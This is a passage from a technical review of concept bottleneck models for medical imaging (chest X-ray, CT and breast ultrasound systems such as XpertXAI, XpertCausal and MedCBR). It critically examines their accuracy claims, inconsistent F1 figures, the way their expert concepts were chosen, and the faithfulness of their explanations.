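Accuracy depended more on the model that scored the concepts than on the source of the concepts. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) reports that accuracy on the same age test was 50.7 per cent with BioViL, 20.1 with the medical model MedCLIP and 15.0 with CLIP. Changing the scorer moved accuracy by up to 36 points, compared with about 12 for changing the source of the concepts. However, CLIP slightly beat BioViL on a test that mixed Covid-19 images from several sources.

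### How far the reversed tests resemble a clinic

In a real hospital, the link between disease and patient group would rarely reverse completely. More often, the link weakens or the scanner changes. The prostate MRI models that Borra and colleagues describe lost only 0.05 AUC on scans from another manufacturer.

Milder shifts can still expose a serious fault. Wu and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, close to guessing, once researchers matched patients on personal and hospital factors. Reversed tests are a good way to check whether a model uses a confounder, but the size of the drop does not predict how much accuracy the model would lose in a clinic.

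KnoBo's training sets are also extreme, because they contain no exceptions. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that how far a model relies on a shortcut depends on the degree of confounding in its training data. A hospital's archive would usually include at least a few malignant lesions from each camera and a few healthy older patients. Developers could show the network these rare combinations more often. In Müller and Berens's experiments, the best methods combined this rebalancing with training that separates disease features from confounder features. That remedy needs no concepts, but unlike KnoBo, it requires someone to know what the confounder is and record it for every image.

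Both skin hospitals and both X-ray collections used in the tests also appear in training, so the tests do not involve an unfamiliar hospital either. Only the pairing of each source with a diagnosis changes between training and testing. KnoBo also learned its skin concepts from images in the same archive that supplied the skin tests, though the team kept the two sets of images separate.

Another weakness of the skin concepts is that they rely on captions written by GPT-4V, a model that describes images. It captioned 56,590 photographs because no large collection of skin images with doctors' reports was available. Yang and colleagues attribute KnoBo's lower accuracy on ordinary skin data to these captions. If GPT-4V tends to write "irregular border" whenever a lesion looks malignant, the score for that concept may also reflect how malignant the lesion looks rather than the shape of its border.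 In one sample caption, GPT-4V judged the size of a lesion from a scale in the photograph. A classifier for "larger than 6 mm" could learn from such captions to respond to the scale itself. Rare diseases are a harder problem, because KnoBo needs a collection of images with text for each type of scan.

A doctor's corrections may not make up for these faults at a new hospital. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that correcting concepts on out-of-domain medical images often takes specialist knowledge and does not consistently improve accuracy. Their method instead looks for concepts that confuse the model on the new images, masks them, and strengthens useful concepts whose scores are too low, all without retraining.

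### Clinicians' rules for a CT model

The CT study by Wu and colleagues also takes its concepts from radiology reports, but on a much larger scale. A language model extracted 376,194 short observations from the reports of 38,317 patients. The system, ACT, compares each new scan with every observation and uses the similarities to combine the observations' text vectors into one vector that describes the scan. Linear probes then predict 221 conditions from that vector, using diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit as labels.

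ACT's description does not restrict a probe as a bottleneck would, because the probe can still use whatever the image encoder captured, as with Schmalwasser's random concepts. Apart from a final rescaling, the description is a linear transformation of 768 image features, and 376,194 phrases are far more than are needed to preserve them all. The phrases are mainly useful for showing what each probe has learned. For this, they are ranked by how closely they align with the probe's weights.

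The rankings look sensible for some conditions but not for many others. The top phrases for bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways, describe widened airways. But only 97 different phrases fill the 221 first places, and one about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranks first for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Such deposits become more common with age, so these probes may be estimating the patient's age or general ill health. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranks first for 15 conditions, including ventilator dependence.

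Clinicians then wrote keyword rules that specify which observations count as evidence for each condition. The rules exclude any mention of drains, stents and other devices. For 86 of the 221 conditions, at least one observation met the rules. The team recomputed the description from the permitted observations alone, a median of 1,744 per condition, and trained new probes. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 with all the observations. AUC rose for 55 conditions and fell for 31.

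These rules take far less expert time than labelling images, and on average they do not reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that changing what a predictor appears to rely on need not make it less accurate. But 1,744 phrases can still carry a lot of information about age, particularly if the image encoder gives older patients higher scores for "pleural effusion" whether or not they have one. The result for hypovolaemia (low blood volume) is more persuasive, because the AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.730 with only 56 observations left. Restricting each probe to the same number of irrelevant phrases would show how much the clinicians' choice contributes. The team acknowledge that their audit describes each probe as a whole and does not show that any patient's prediction used a confounder, or stopped using one after the restriction.

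## Lung cancer on chest X-rays with features chosen by a radiologist

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, had a radiologist choose the concepts before training began, whereas clinicians in the CT study filtered phrases that a language model had already extracted from reports. Their first model, later named ClinicXAI, separates cancerous X-rays from healthy ones. Its successor, XpertXAI, covers six classes. For a third model, XpertCausal, a radiologist also specified which diseases produce which findings. The team argue that explanations are better when an expert chooses the concepts. A radiologist rated XpertXAI's explanations highly, but XpertXAI also differed in several other ways from the models it was compared with, so the choice of concepts may not be the reason.

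### ClinicXAI: from 28 phrases to six concepts

The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that pairs each image with the report a radiologist wrote about it. ClinicXAI gets its concept labels from the reports.

1. A consultant radiologist read a random sample of 100 reports on cancerous and healthy scans and highlighted the phrases that would matter in a diagnosis by eye. After the team removed duplicates and irrelevant phrases, 28 were left, 24 for cancer and 4 for a healthy scan.
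2. A program searched the findings and impression sections of every report for these phrases. It ignored negative mentions, so "no nodule" did not count as a nodule.
3. InceptionV3, an image network, learned to predict from the X-ray which phrases its report contained.
4. A separate label predictor learned to tell cancerous from healthy using the phrases found in the reports, as in Koh's independent training.

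At first, the concept predictor's top-scoring phrase matched the report for only 27.3 per cent of scans. The radiologist then sorted the 28 phrases into six groups: mass, nodule, irregular hilum (where airways and blood vessels enter the lung), irregular lung tissue, irregular mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and unremarkable. The top-scoring group matched the report 97.1 per cent of the time.

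Most of this jump probably comes from making the task easier. "Normal", "unremarkable" and "lungs clear" had been separate concepts, even though an X-ray can't show which of these words a radiologist will pick. The collection also has equal numbers of cancerous and healthy scans, so a program that always answered "unremarkable" would be right about half the time. The team report the 97.1 per cent for their whole collection of 2,374 reports, which would include the scans used for training.

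The grouping also improved the diagnosis. The table gives F1 scores for three label predictors: a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the concepts; a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes by the widest possible gap; and a small neural network.

| Label predictor | 28 phrases | Six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.757 | 0.942 |
| SVM | 0.646 | 0.941 |
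| Neural network | 0.632 | 0.937 |
| InceptionV3, no concepts | 0.780 | 0.780 |

All three versions were less accurate than the black box when they used 28 phrases, and more accurate when they used six groups. The images, reports and networks were the same in both columns, so this is good evidence that the form of a concept list matters.

However, some of the groups of phrases include the diagnosis itself. "Mass" includes "lung cancer", "carcinoma", "tumor" and "neoplasm", and "unremarkable" includes "normal". The explanation "cancer, because there is a mass" may therefore come from training on reports that only said the scan showed cancer. KnoBo's question about lung collapse had the same problem.

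The size of the lead over InceptionV3 is also odd. Telling "unremarkable" from the other five groups is almost the same task as telling healthy from cancerous, yet the same kind of network did very well on the first task and much worse on the second. A bottleneck cannot add information to an image, so the gap more likely comes from cleaner training labels or better training settings for the concept predictor.

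### XpertXAI: 17 concepts for six classes

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) extended the method to 35,893 pairs of images and reports. A tenth of the pairs (3,590) formed the test set. A consultant radiologist again highlighted phrases in a sample of reports for each class and grouped the phrases by meaning.

| Class | Concepts |
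|---|---|
| Healthy | Unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | Mass, nodule, irregular hilum, adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), irregular lung tissue |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection, opacities |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Effusion, fluid, costophrenic angle, meniscus sign |
| Cardiomegaly | Enlarged heart |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Absent lung markings, irregular diaphragm |

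The radiologist listed the features in about 20 minutes, and software then labelled every report. This saving of expert time is a strong practical argument for the method, since a dermatologist labelling the 22 SkinCon concepts by hand would get through only a few images in 20 minutes.

The concept list makes the label predictor's task easy. Every concept belongs to a single class, and some concepts restate their class. For example, "cardiomegaly" means an enlarged heart. The class labels also came from report text, through an automatic labelling tool, so high accuracy partly measures how well the outputs of two programs match on the wording of the same report. The lung cancer class is MIMIC-CXR's "lung lesion" label renamed, and that label was not confirmed by biopsy.

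### XCBs: concepts that nobody chose

The main rival in the comparison is XCBs, from *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023), in which software finds the concepts. The method trains two bottlenecks side by side, one for the X-ray and one for its report. Each predicts the diagnosis from a short row of unnamed on-off units (20 for MIMIC-CXR). A penalty on the difference between the two rows pushes the image model towards features that also appear in the report. In the text model, units compete for words, and each unit is named after the words it weights most heavily. Only the image model runs on new patients.

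Alukaev's team tested XCBs on 15,000 MIMIC-CXR examples with two classes, normal and abnormal. The black-box model had an F1 of 0.77, a CBM supervised with 14 labelled findings had 0.75, and XCBs had 0.74. A CBM with concepts from GPT-3 and labels from CLIP had 0.73. The CBM supervised with named findings therefore scored about 0.01 higher than XCBs, which learned their own concepts.

To check the names, a radiologist answered ten questions. Each showed five X-rays, the words XCBs had attached to them, and one word that did not belong, which the radiologist had to find. XCBs scored 0.72 out of a possible 1, and the GPT-3 version scored 0.66. Ten questions are too few to establish a difference that small. Alukaev and colleagues warn that XCBs lack "guarantees of faithfulness".

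### Classification results, and F1 scores that do not add up

Rafferty's team trained InceptionV3, XCBs and three versions of XpertXAI on the six-class data. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. F1 is normally their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The last column gives F1 calculated this way from the printed precision and recall.

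| Model | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.555 | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.631 |
| XCBs | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.793 |
| XpertXAI, decision tree | 0.832 | 0.892 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| XpertXAI, SVM | 0.656 | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.738 |
| XpertXAI, neural network | 0.722 | 0.639 | 0.688 | 0.678 |

Only the XCBs row has an F1 that agrees with its precision and recall. Averaging over six classes can cause some disagreement, but F1 in any one class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is never larger than their ordinary mean. If all three columns weight the classes in the same way, the averaged F1 therefore can't exceed the ordinary mean of the averaged precision and recall. For InceptionV3 that limit is 0.643, but the printed F1 is 0.740, which is higher than both its precision and its recall. The three XpertXAI rows also exceed their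 limits, by smaller amounts.

So the team either averaged the columns in different ways or made a mistake. They call InceptionV3's 0.74 a macro-average, which weights every class equally, so perhaps their precision and recall use other weights. The paper doesn't report results for each class, so readers can't check. The decision tree ranks first on either calculation, but the neural network ranks below InceptionV3 by the printed F1 and above it by the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

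The difference between label predictors is a more important result in this table. All three versions of XpertXAI use the radiologist's 17 concepts, but replacing the neural network with a decision tree raised the printed F1 by 0.178, more than twice the decision-tree version's lead over XCBs (0.074). With either of the other two label predictors, XpertXAI was less accurate than XCBs, so the radiologist's concepts were not enough on their own to beat concepts that nobody had chosen.

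The tree may do well because independent training leads it to round the concept scores. A tree trained on zeros and ones usually splits each concept at 0.5, so it treats a new patient's score of 0.7 as "present". A neural network trained on zeros and ones does not round this way, and it was not trained on intermediate scores. This explanation would also fit the ClinicXAI results, where the tree did much better than the other models with the poorly predicted phrases and about as well as them once the concept scores were accurate. If this explanation is right, rounding also limits leakage.

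### Two concepts against five

The team compared the systems' explanations by counting how many of the concepts in each test report also appeared in each system's output. One of the systems was CXR-LLaVA, a vision-language model that writes reports about X-rays.

| System | Explanation | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-LLaVA | Written report | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.658 | 0.527 |
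| XCBs | Five concepts | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.799 | 0.696 |
| XpertXAI | Two concepts | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.823 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot exceed their ordinary mean, but every F1 reported here does. Recalculating F1 from the reported precision and recall would increase XpertXAI's lead over XCBs from 0.043 to 0.127.

The comparison also favours XpertXAI because it trained on tens of thousands of labels that a program made from the radiologist's phrase list, and the same program used the same list to find the "true" concepts in the test reports. XCBs never received the list, and the scoring could not credit it for correctly identifying a sign that the radiologist had left out. XpertXAI should therefore have an advantage whoever wrote the list.

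The number of concepts in an explanation also affects precision. If a report contains two of the listed concepts, a system that must name five can reach a precision of at most 0.40, while a system that names two can reach 1. Naming more concepts helps recall, because five guesses have more chances to include a given concept. XpertXAI had the higher recall even though it named only two, which is the most impressive result in the table, although it still depends on the shared list.

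The precision and recall figures are also hard to reconcile. If XCBs listed five concepts per X-ray and 58.8 per cent were right, an average of 2.9 per X-ray were right, and a recall of 0.854 would mean that the average report contained 3.4 concepts. The same calculation for XpertXAI gives 1.8. The reports were the same for both systems, so the team cannot have pooled the concepts in this simple way. XCBs' five concepts include some with strongly negative scores, and perhaps the team counted those as "absent".

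### One radiologist and 60 X-rays

A radiologist with over ten years' experience then rated explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays from 0 (fully irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The explanations came from the three systems above and from heat maps made by applying LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to InceptionV3.

The heat maps mostly scored 0. They often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on healthy scans but missed small nodules and masses near the hilum. XCBs often scored 2 or 3 on cancerous scans but named abnormalities on healthy ones. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy scan and on most of the cancerous ones. The radiologist's only complaint was that it sometimes confused masses with nodules.

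One cancerous scan showed a mass at the hilum. XpertXAI identified "mass" and "irregular hilum". XCBs also identified the mass but wrongly added consolidation, and scored 2. According to Rafferty and colleagues, CXR-LLaVA generated a report of clear lungs and a possible pneumothorax, and scored 0.

The same person may have chosen the concepts and rated them, which could have biased the ratings. The paper refers to "a consultant radiologist", "our expert radiologist" and "a radiologist with over 10 years of experience", but does not make clear whether these are the same person or whether any of them is an author. A radiologist who had decided that "irregular hilum" was the right term would naturally find it relevant. The paper also does not mention hiding which system produced each explanation. Blinding would have been easy for the two concept bottlenecks but hard for heat maps, which look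 nothing like a list of words.

The perfect score on healthy scans means less than it seems to because XpertXAI has only one healthy concept, "unremarkable", which gives little reason for calling a scan healthy. The rating would be more informative for a healthy scan that resembled a diseased one.

For lung cancer, one radiologist found XpertXAI's short lists more relevant than five other kinds of explanation. Because there was only one rater, there is no measure of how far radiologists agree about relevance. The ratings do not cover the other four diseases.

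### The explanation leaves out the label predictor

XpertXAI's explanation consists of the two concepts that the concept predictor scores highest. The label predictor does not affect it, so a given X-ray would get the same explanation with the tree, the SVM or the neural network, even when they disagreed about the diagnosis.

Suppose the concept predictor gives "mass" 0.9, "effusion" 0.3 and everything else less. The explanation lists the two highest-scoring concepts, "mass, effusion", but a tree that splits at 0.5 treats the effusion as absent. The path through the tree, which is the series of splits that led to this patient's prediction, would be a more faithful explanation and no harder to read.

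The radiologist's ratings measure how plausible the explanations are. The team reports no test of faithfulness, such as correcting concept scores and recomputing the diagnosis, removing the named concepts, or measuring leakage.

*Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2024), the revised paper that introduced the name ClinicXAI, tested the model against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier fail. ClinicXAI resisted them significantly better than InceptionV3. This resistance is useful, but a model that has it can still give the wrong reasons for its diagnoses.

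There can be a simple way to test the second step. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes keeping only the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction, then removing only those three. As a control, the researchers did the same with three random concepts that had also counted in favour of the prediction. In one set of results, accuracy was 79.2 per cent with only the top three concepts and 54.9 per cent with only three random ones. Accuracy fell to 12.9 per cent when the top three were removed, and to 47.8 per cent when three random ones were removed. XpertXAI could be tested in the same way without any new labels.

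The step from X-ray to concept score needs a different test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) checks whether concept scores depend on the part of the image where the concept is. To evaluate the heat maps, Rafferty's team used 921 X-rays from another collection, VinDr-CXR, on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. They could also have used these boxes to test the concept scores, by blurring a boxed mass and checking whether the "mass" score fell.

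### Changing only the concept list

To isolate the radiologist's contribution, an experiment could use the MIMIC-CXR images and reports to compare three lists of 17 concepts: one from a radiologist, one from a language model, and one made of common phrases drawn at random from the reports. For each list, the same program would label the reports, the same networks would learn from the labels, and the same number of concepts would be shown. The lists should also contain concepts of similar frequency, because a rare finding gives the network fewer examples to learn from.

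The marking scheme would have to be independent of all three lists. Other radiologists could describe the test images in their own words, and rate explanations without knowing which list produced them. Tests of faithfulness could run alongside, because the diagnosis may not depend most on the best-rated list.

Several medical studies have done parts of this, but none appears to have done all of it. AdaCBM came closest by comparing a doctor's phrases with GPT-4's, but only on accuracy.

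Outside medicine, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares two concept lists on each of several image networks, changing nothing else. In the four results below, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with a general predefined vocabulary than with concepts written by a language model.

| Image network | Predefined vocabulary | Language model's list |
|---|---|---|
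| Swin V2 Base | 82.60 | 80.34 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 82.80 | 80.24 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 86.40 | 84.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.30 | 76.37 |

This result shows that a concept list written for the task can do worse than a general vocabulary. It doesn't show that clinicians choose better concepts, because the general vocabulary wasn't an expert's choice. The paper attributes the difference to spurious associations in language models' lists, but accuracy alone can't confirm that.

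*Augmenting Continual Learning of Diseases with LLM-Generated Visual Concepts* (2025) compares concepts generated by different language models but includes no list from a human expert. The concepts guide a system that learns to recognise new diseases in stages. Concepts from a specialised medical model gave slightly better results than those from three general models, so medical knowledge may help a little.

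In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), clinical experts helped finalize 34 ultrasound concepts for ovarian masses, while a program extracted ten chest X-ray concepts from reports. The type of image changes along with the source of the concepts, so the results can't separate their effects. The researchers went further than XpertXAI by adjusting the weights of misleading concepts, and they showed cases in which this corrected the diagnosis.

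Such experiments are expensive on real datasets because every new list of concepts needs new labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers synthetic datasets in which researchers can vary the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels separately. These datasets could show how much harm a missing or redundant concept does, but not whether a radiologist would have avoided the mistake.

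*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which introduced the GPT-3 and CLIP system that Alukaev's team used for comparison, acknowledges that automatically generated concept lists can miss important concepts that require domain knowledge, and may work best in collaboration with a human expert. For medical datasets that have concept labels, it recommends methods that use them. This advice supports supervision as much as expert choice, and XpertXAI combines the two.

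### XpertCausal: which diseases cause which findings

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tested another kind of expert input, with a better control. A label predictor usually goes from findings to disease. XpertCausal instead models how diseases produce findings, then works backwards from the findings to the disease. Medical diagnosis programs used this approach in the early 1990s, with findings entered by hand.

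A radiologist refined the concepts to 11 and graded the link between each concept and each of six labels as strong, weak or absent.

| Label | Strong links | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious malignancy | Mass; nodular disease; irregular hilum or mediastinum | Opacities; pleural disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis; consolidation; infection | Nodular disease; opacities; pleural disease |
| Pleural effusion | Pleural disease | Mass; absent lung markings |
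| Cardiac failure | Enlarged heart | Irregular hilum or mediastinum; opacities; pleural disease |
| Pneumothorax | Absent lung markings | Pleural disease |
| No relevant finding | Unremarkable | |

Of the 66 possible links, the radiologist allowed 21. Unlike XpertXAI's list, this one lets diseases share findings, as they do in patients.

The model combines the links with a "noisy-OR". Each disease that is present gets its own chance to produce a finding, and the finding is absent only if every one of them fails:

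P(cₖ = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) Π (1 − ηⱼₖ), where the product runs over the diseases j that are present.

Here ηⱼₖ is the strength of the link from disease j to finding k, and λₖ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason. Training adjusts the strengths but cannot create a link that the radiologist ruled out. The model diagnoses a patient using Bayes' rule. For every possible combination of diseases, it calculates how well that combination would account for the predicted concept scores and weights the result by how common the combination was in the training data.

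An invented example shows what this adds. Suppose pneumonia and cardiac failure each affect 10 per cent of patients independently, and either produces opacities with strength 0.6. Cardiac failure also enlarges the heart, with strength 0.8. Each finding has a 5 per cent chance of appearing for other reasons. Given only that there are opacities, the probability of pneumonia is 40 per cent. If the heart is also found to be enlarged, the model lowers the probability to 17 per cent, much as a radiologist would, because cardiac failure now accounts for the opacities.

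The team used 40,083 image-report pairs and set aside a tenth for testing. They compared XpertCausal with InceptionV3, XpertXAI's decision tree and an otherwise similar model that could learn all 66 links from data. All but InceptionV3 used the same concept predictor. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Calibration error |
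|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in this line of work that a radiologist's knowledge improves a model, because the two models use the same images, concepts and concept predictor. The radiologist's links added 0.034 to the AUC. The comparison tests only the choice of links, though, because the radiologist chose the concepts for both models.

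The reason for the gain is less certain. The model with learned links could in principle have learned the same 21 links and set the other 45 to zero. It started from uniform strengths, while XpertCausal started from the radiologist's grades, so part of the gain may come from a better starting point. A run with the radiologist's starting values but no forbidden links would test this, and a run with 21 random links would test whether having fewer links is enough to help. The paper gives no error ranges.

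Another doubt is that this time the team derived both the concepts and the diagnoses from the same reports, using phrase lists that a radiologist had curated. If the lists for pneumonia and for its findings reflect one radiologist's view of which findings go with pneumonia, the links between them may partly result from how the team made the labels. Diagnoses from a source outside the report, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, would avoid this.

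The lead over InceptionV3 should also be treated with some caution. The shared concept predictor, which uses the same architecture, detected an enlarged heart with an AUC of 0.87 and pleural disease with 0.84. A network that can do this should be able to detect cardiac failure and pleural effusion directly with an average AUC well above 0.68. The team trained the concept predictor with a loss function designed for rare findings, but does not report doing the same for the baseline.

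Without the radiologist's constraints, the model learned some strange links, the strongest being from pneumothorax to "unremarkable" (0.46) and from suspicious malignancy to "unremarkable" (0.34). Rafferty and colleagues consider these clinically implausible and think expert knowledge should exclude them. But the links may come from the labelling. A report that describes a pneumothorax can also call the heart unremarkable, and a program that searches for phrases would record both. Forbidding the link keeps this error from affecting the diagnosis, but X-rays with a collapsed lung would still be labelled "unremarkable". A radiologist could help more by reading a few dozen of those reports and correcting the phrase list.

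The team use "graph faithfulness" to mean how closely the link strengths match the radiologist's grades. Links that the radiologist had marked as absent had an average strength of 0.09 in the learned model and exactly 0 in XpertCausal, where no other value was possible. Such agreement makes the model's reasoning plausible to a radiologist, but no one has yet tested whether the concept scores respond to the right parts of the X-ray.

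XpertCausal corrects the main flaw in XpertXAI's explanations, because it ranks concepts by how much each one contributed to the diagnosis. For another X-ray of a hilar mass, XpertXAI gave "mass" and "opacities", while XpertCausal gave "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", the two concepts in the report. Over the whole test set, XpertCausal's top few concepts matched the reports best, although the model with learned links did slightly better when each model gave five. No radiologist has yet rated these explanations, but the team plans such an evaluation. The ratings will be more convincing if they come from other radiologists, because a single radiologist designed both the concepts and the links.

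## Cancer imaging with standard reporting terms: missing information and scarce labels

Breast radiologists share a standard list of concepts, so the developer of a breast cancer model does not have to ask one radiologist to choose them. The list is part of the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which first appeared in 1992. BI-RADS defines terms for describing a lesion and a scale of categories for the chance that it is cancer. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026) give the chance for each category in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?*

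| BI-RADS category | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| 2 (benign) | Essentially 0% |
| 3 (probably benign) | Up to 2% |
| 4A | Over 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B | Over 10%, up to 50% |
| 4C | Over 50%, below 95% |
| 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) | 95% or more |

A category 3 lesion usually gets another scan after six months, while any category 4 lesion calls for a biopsy.

Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, built a system called MedCBR around this vocabulary. Their ultrasound test used BUS-BRA, a collection of 1,875 images from 1,064 patients with biopsy results. A radiologist labelled each lesion for 15 concepts:

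- **Margins:** circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct, angular, microlobulated (finely scalloped), spiculated (spiky)
- **Shape:** regular
- **Echo pattern:** hypoechoic (dark), hyperechoic (bright), heterogeneous, cystic
- **Behind the lesion:** shadowing, enhancement
- **Other findings:** halo, skin thickening, calcifications

The list omits orientation, although BI-RADS includes it and treats a lesion taller than it is wide as suspicious. The omission is odd because two radiologists who described 245 lesions in *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* (Elverici, Zengin and colleagues, 2013) agreed on orientation more than on any other feature.

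### What a list of findings can miss

Harmanani and colleagues object to two assumptions behind a standard CBM: that the concept list is complete and free of errors, and that the diagnosis follows mechanically from the concepts present. A radiologist may put a lesion in a higher BI-RADS category because something subtle in the image is worrying, even though each listed feature looks benign. The concepts omit this information, so a CBM must either do without it or leak it through the concept scores.

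Experiments with mammograms make this plausible. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, experts did better than chance at picking out mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer, although the images showed no visible sign of it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* describes similar judgements after a half-second glimpse. One hypothesis is that these judgements reflect the texture of the whole breast, which no description of a lesion would capture. But performance can be better than chance and still be poor, and none of these experiments used ultrasound.

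Some gaps are easier to fix because radiologists can name what is missing. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS added "non-mass lesion" to its ultrasound terms, for abnormal areas that do not form a distinct lump. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, the term is particularly useful for invasive lobular carcinoma. A CBM limited to the terms in the 2013 edition had no concept for non-mass lesions.

One way to estimate how much information a vocabulary leaves out is to add an unnamed unit to the bottleneck. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) did this with a model trained and tested on 8,854 images from 994 women. The model's five concepts were BI-RADS properties, each reduced to "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The extra unit raised the AUC for cancer from 0.865 to 0.875, well within the uncertainty of about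 0.03 either way. Some of the gain may also come from recovering detail lost by reducing each property to two options.

The extra unit had a clearer effect on corrections. Bunnell and colleagues replaced wrong concept scores with values just on the correct side of the threshold, again using stored labels. This raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.875 in the model without the unit, but left it at 0.875 in the model with it. They suggest that the second model relies on the unnamed feature instead of the BI-RADS ones. Adding an unnamed unit to cover missing concepts may therefore remove the main benefit of named concepts, which is that correcting them can improve the prediction.

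### Guideline text and a reasoning model

MedCBR fills the gap with text and a direct route from image to diagnosis.

1. For each training image, a vision-language model writes a short report. It receives the image, the radiologist's concept labels, the true diagnosis and a BI-RADS guideline. A radiologist checked the reports.
2. The team train CLIP to match each image with its report. At the same time, two sets of outputs learn to predict the concepts and the diagnosis from the image features.
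3. For a new patient, a language model built for step-by-step reasoning receives the predicted diagnosis, the predicted concepts and the guideline, and writes an explanation.

In step 2, MedCBR predicts the diagnosis from the image features, not from the concepts, so correcting a concept cannot change the diagnosis. It is therefore similar to the multitask model that Koh's team tested on knee images and is not a CBM.

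The table shows the AUC for cancer in per cent. The mammograms come from another public collection, CBIS-DDSM.

| Model | Ultrasound | Mammography |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 84.8 | 79.6 |
| CBM built on CLIP | 91.8 | 81.8 |
| CBM built on CLIP, with reports | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| Black-box CLIP | 93.5 | 82.4 |
| Concepts and diagnosis in parallel, no reports | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| MedCBR | 94.2 | 84.0 |

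On ultrasound, MedCBR scores 9.4 points higher than the standard CBM, but building the CBM on CLIP alone gives 7.0 of those points. MedCBR scores only 0.7 points higher than the black box, which is less than the black box's standard deviation of 1.2.

These results give the incompleteness argument only mild support. With the same image network, forcing the diagnosis through the concepts lowered performance by 1.7 points on ultrasound and 0.6 on mammography. The bottleneck with reports did slightly better than the black box on mammography. But leakage could be hiding a larger gap. Training a classifier on the radiologist's 15 labels alone would show how much diagnostic information they contain, but the paper does not report this test.

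MedCBR also detected concepts better than the standard CBM, BiomedCLIP and a general CLIP model, at least for the subset that the team considered most relevant to cancer. At the chosen threshold, it found 82.5 per cent of the cancers on ultrasound and cleared 94.3 per cent of the benign lesions. Radiologists found 93.9 per cent of the cancers and cleared 75.8 per cent of the benign lesions, so MedCBR would spare many women a biopsy but miss more cancers.

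### An explanation written after the diagnosis

The reasoning model never receives the image, and its text cannot affect the classifier's diagnosis. Its instructions begin "Assuming the diagnosis is correct". The model is also instructed to assess how well each concept agrees with the diagnosis, but its main task is to justify the diagnosis the classifier has already made.

In one published ultrasound example, the classifier called a lesion benign although the system had detected a suspicious, heterogeneous echo pattern. The reasoning model wrote that "the model's confidence in a benign diagnosis implies this feature is not definitive". This is circular because it uses the diagnosis to dismiss evidence against it. For a mammogram with clustered pleomorphic calcifications (specks of varied shape), the reasoning model chose category 3, again citing the benign diagnosis. BI-RADS puts fine pleomorphic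 calcifications in category 4B, for which biopsy is recommended. Both lesions were benign, but the same reasoning could reassure a radiologist about a cancer that the classifier had missed.

The reasoning model does not always accept the classifier's answer. When Harmanani and colleagues tried the system on birds, the reasoning model rejected one wrong identification because the bill, underparts and tail did not match the field guide. For another bird, it kept the classifier's answer by suggesting that an orange upper tail was really the species' faint orange crown.

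A radiologist scored the explanations for 20 cases from each collection. The table compares the ultrasound scores with diagnostic performance on the larger test set, all in per cent. Qwen2.5-VL and MedGemma are ready-made vision-language models that were given the image and the guideline.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | MedGemma | MedCBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts interpreted correctly | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
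| Concepts combined coherently | 100 | 100 | 98.3 |
| BI-RADS category fits the findings | 98 | 99 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 30 | 35 | 82.5 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 0 | 85 | 94.3 |

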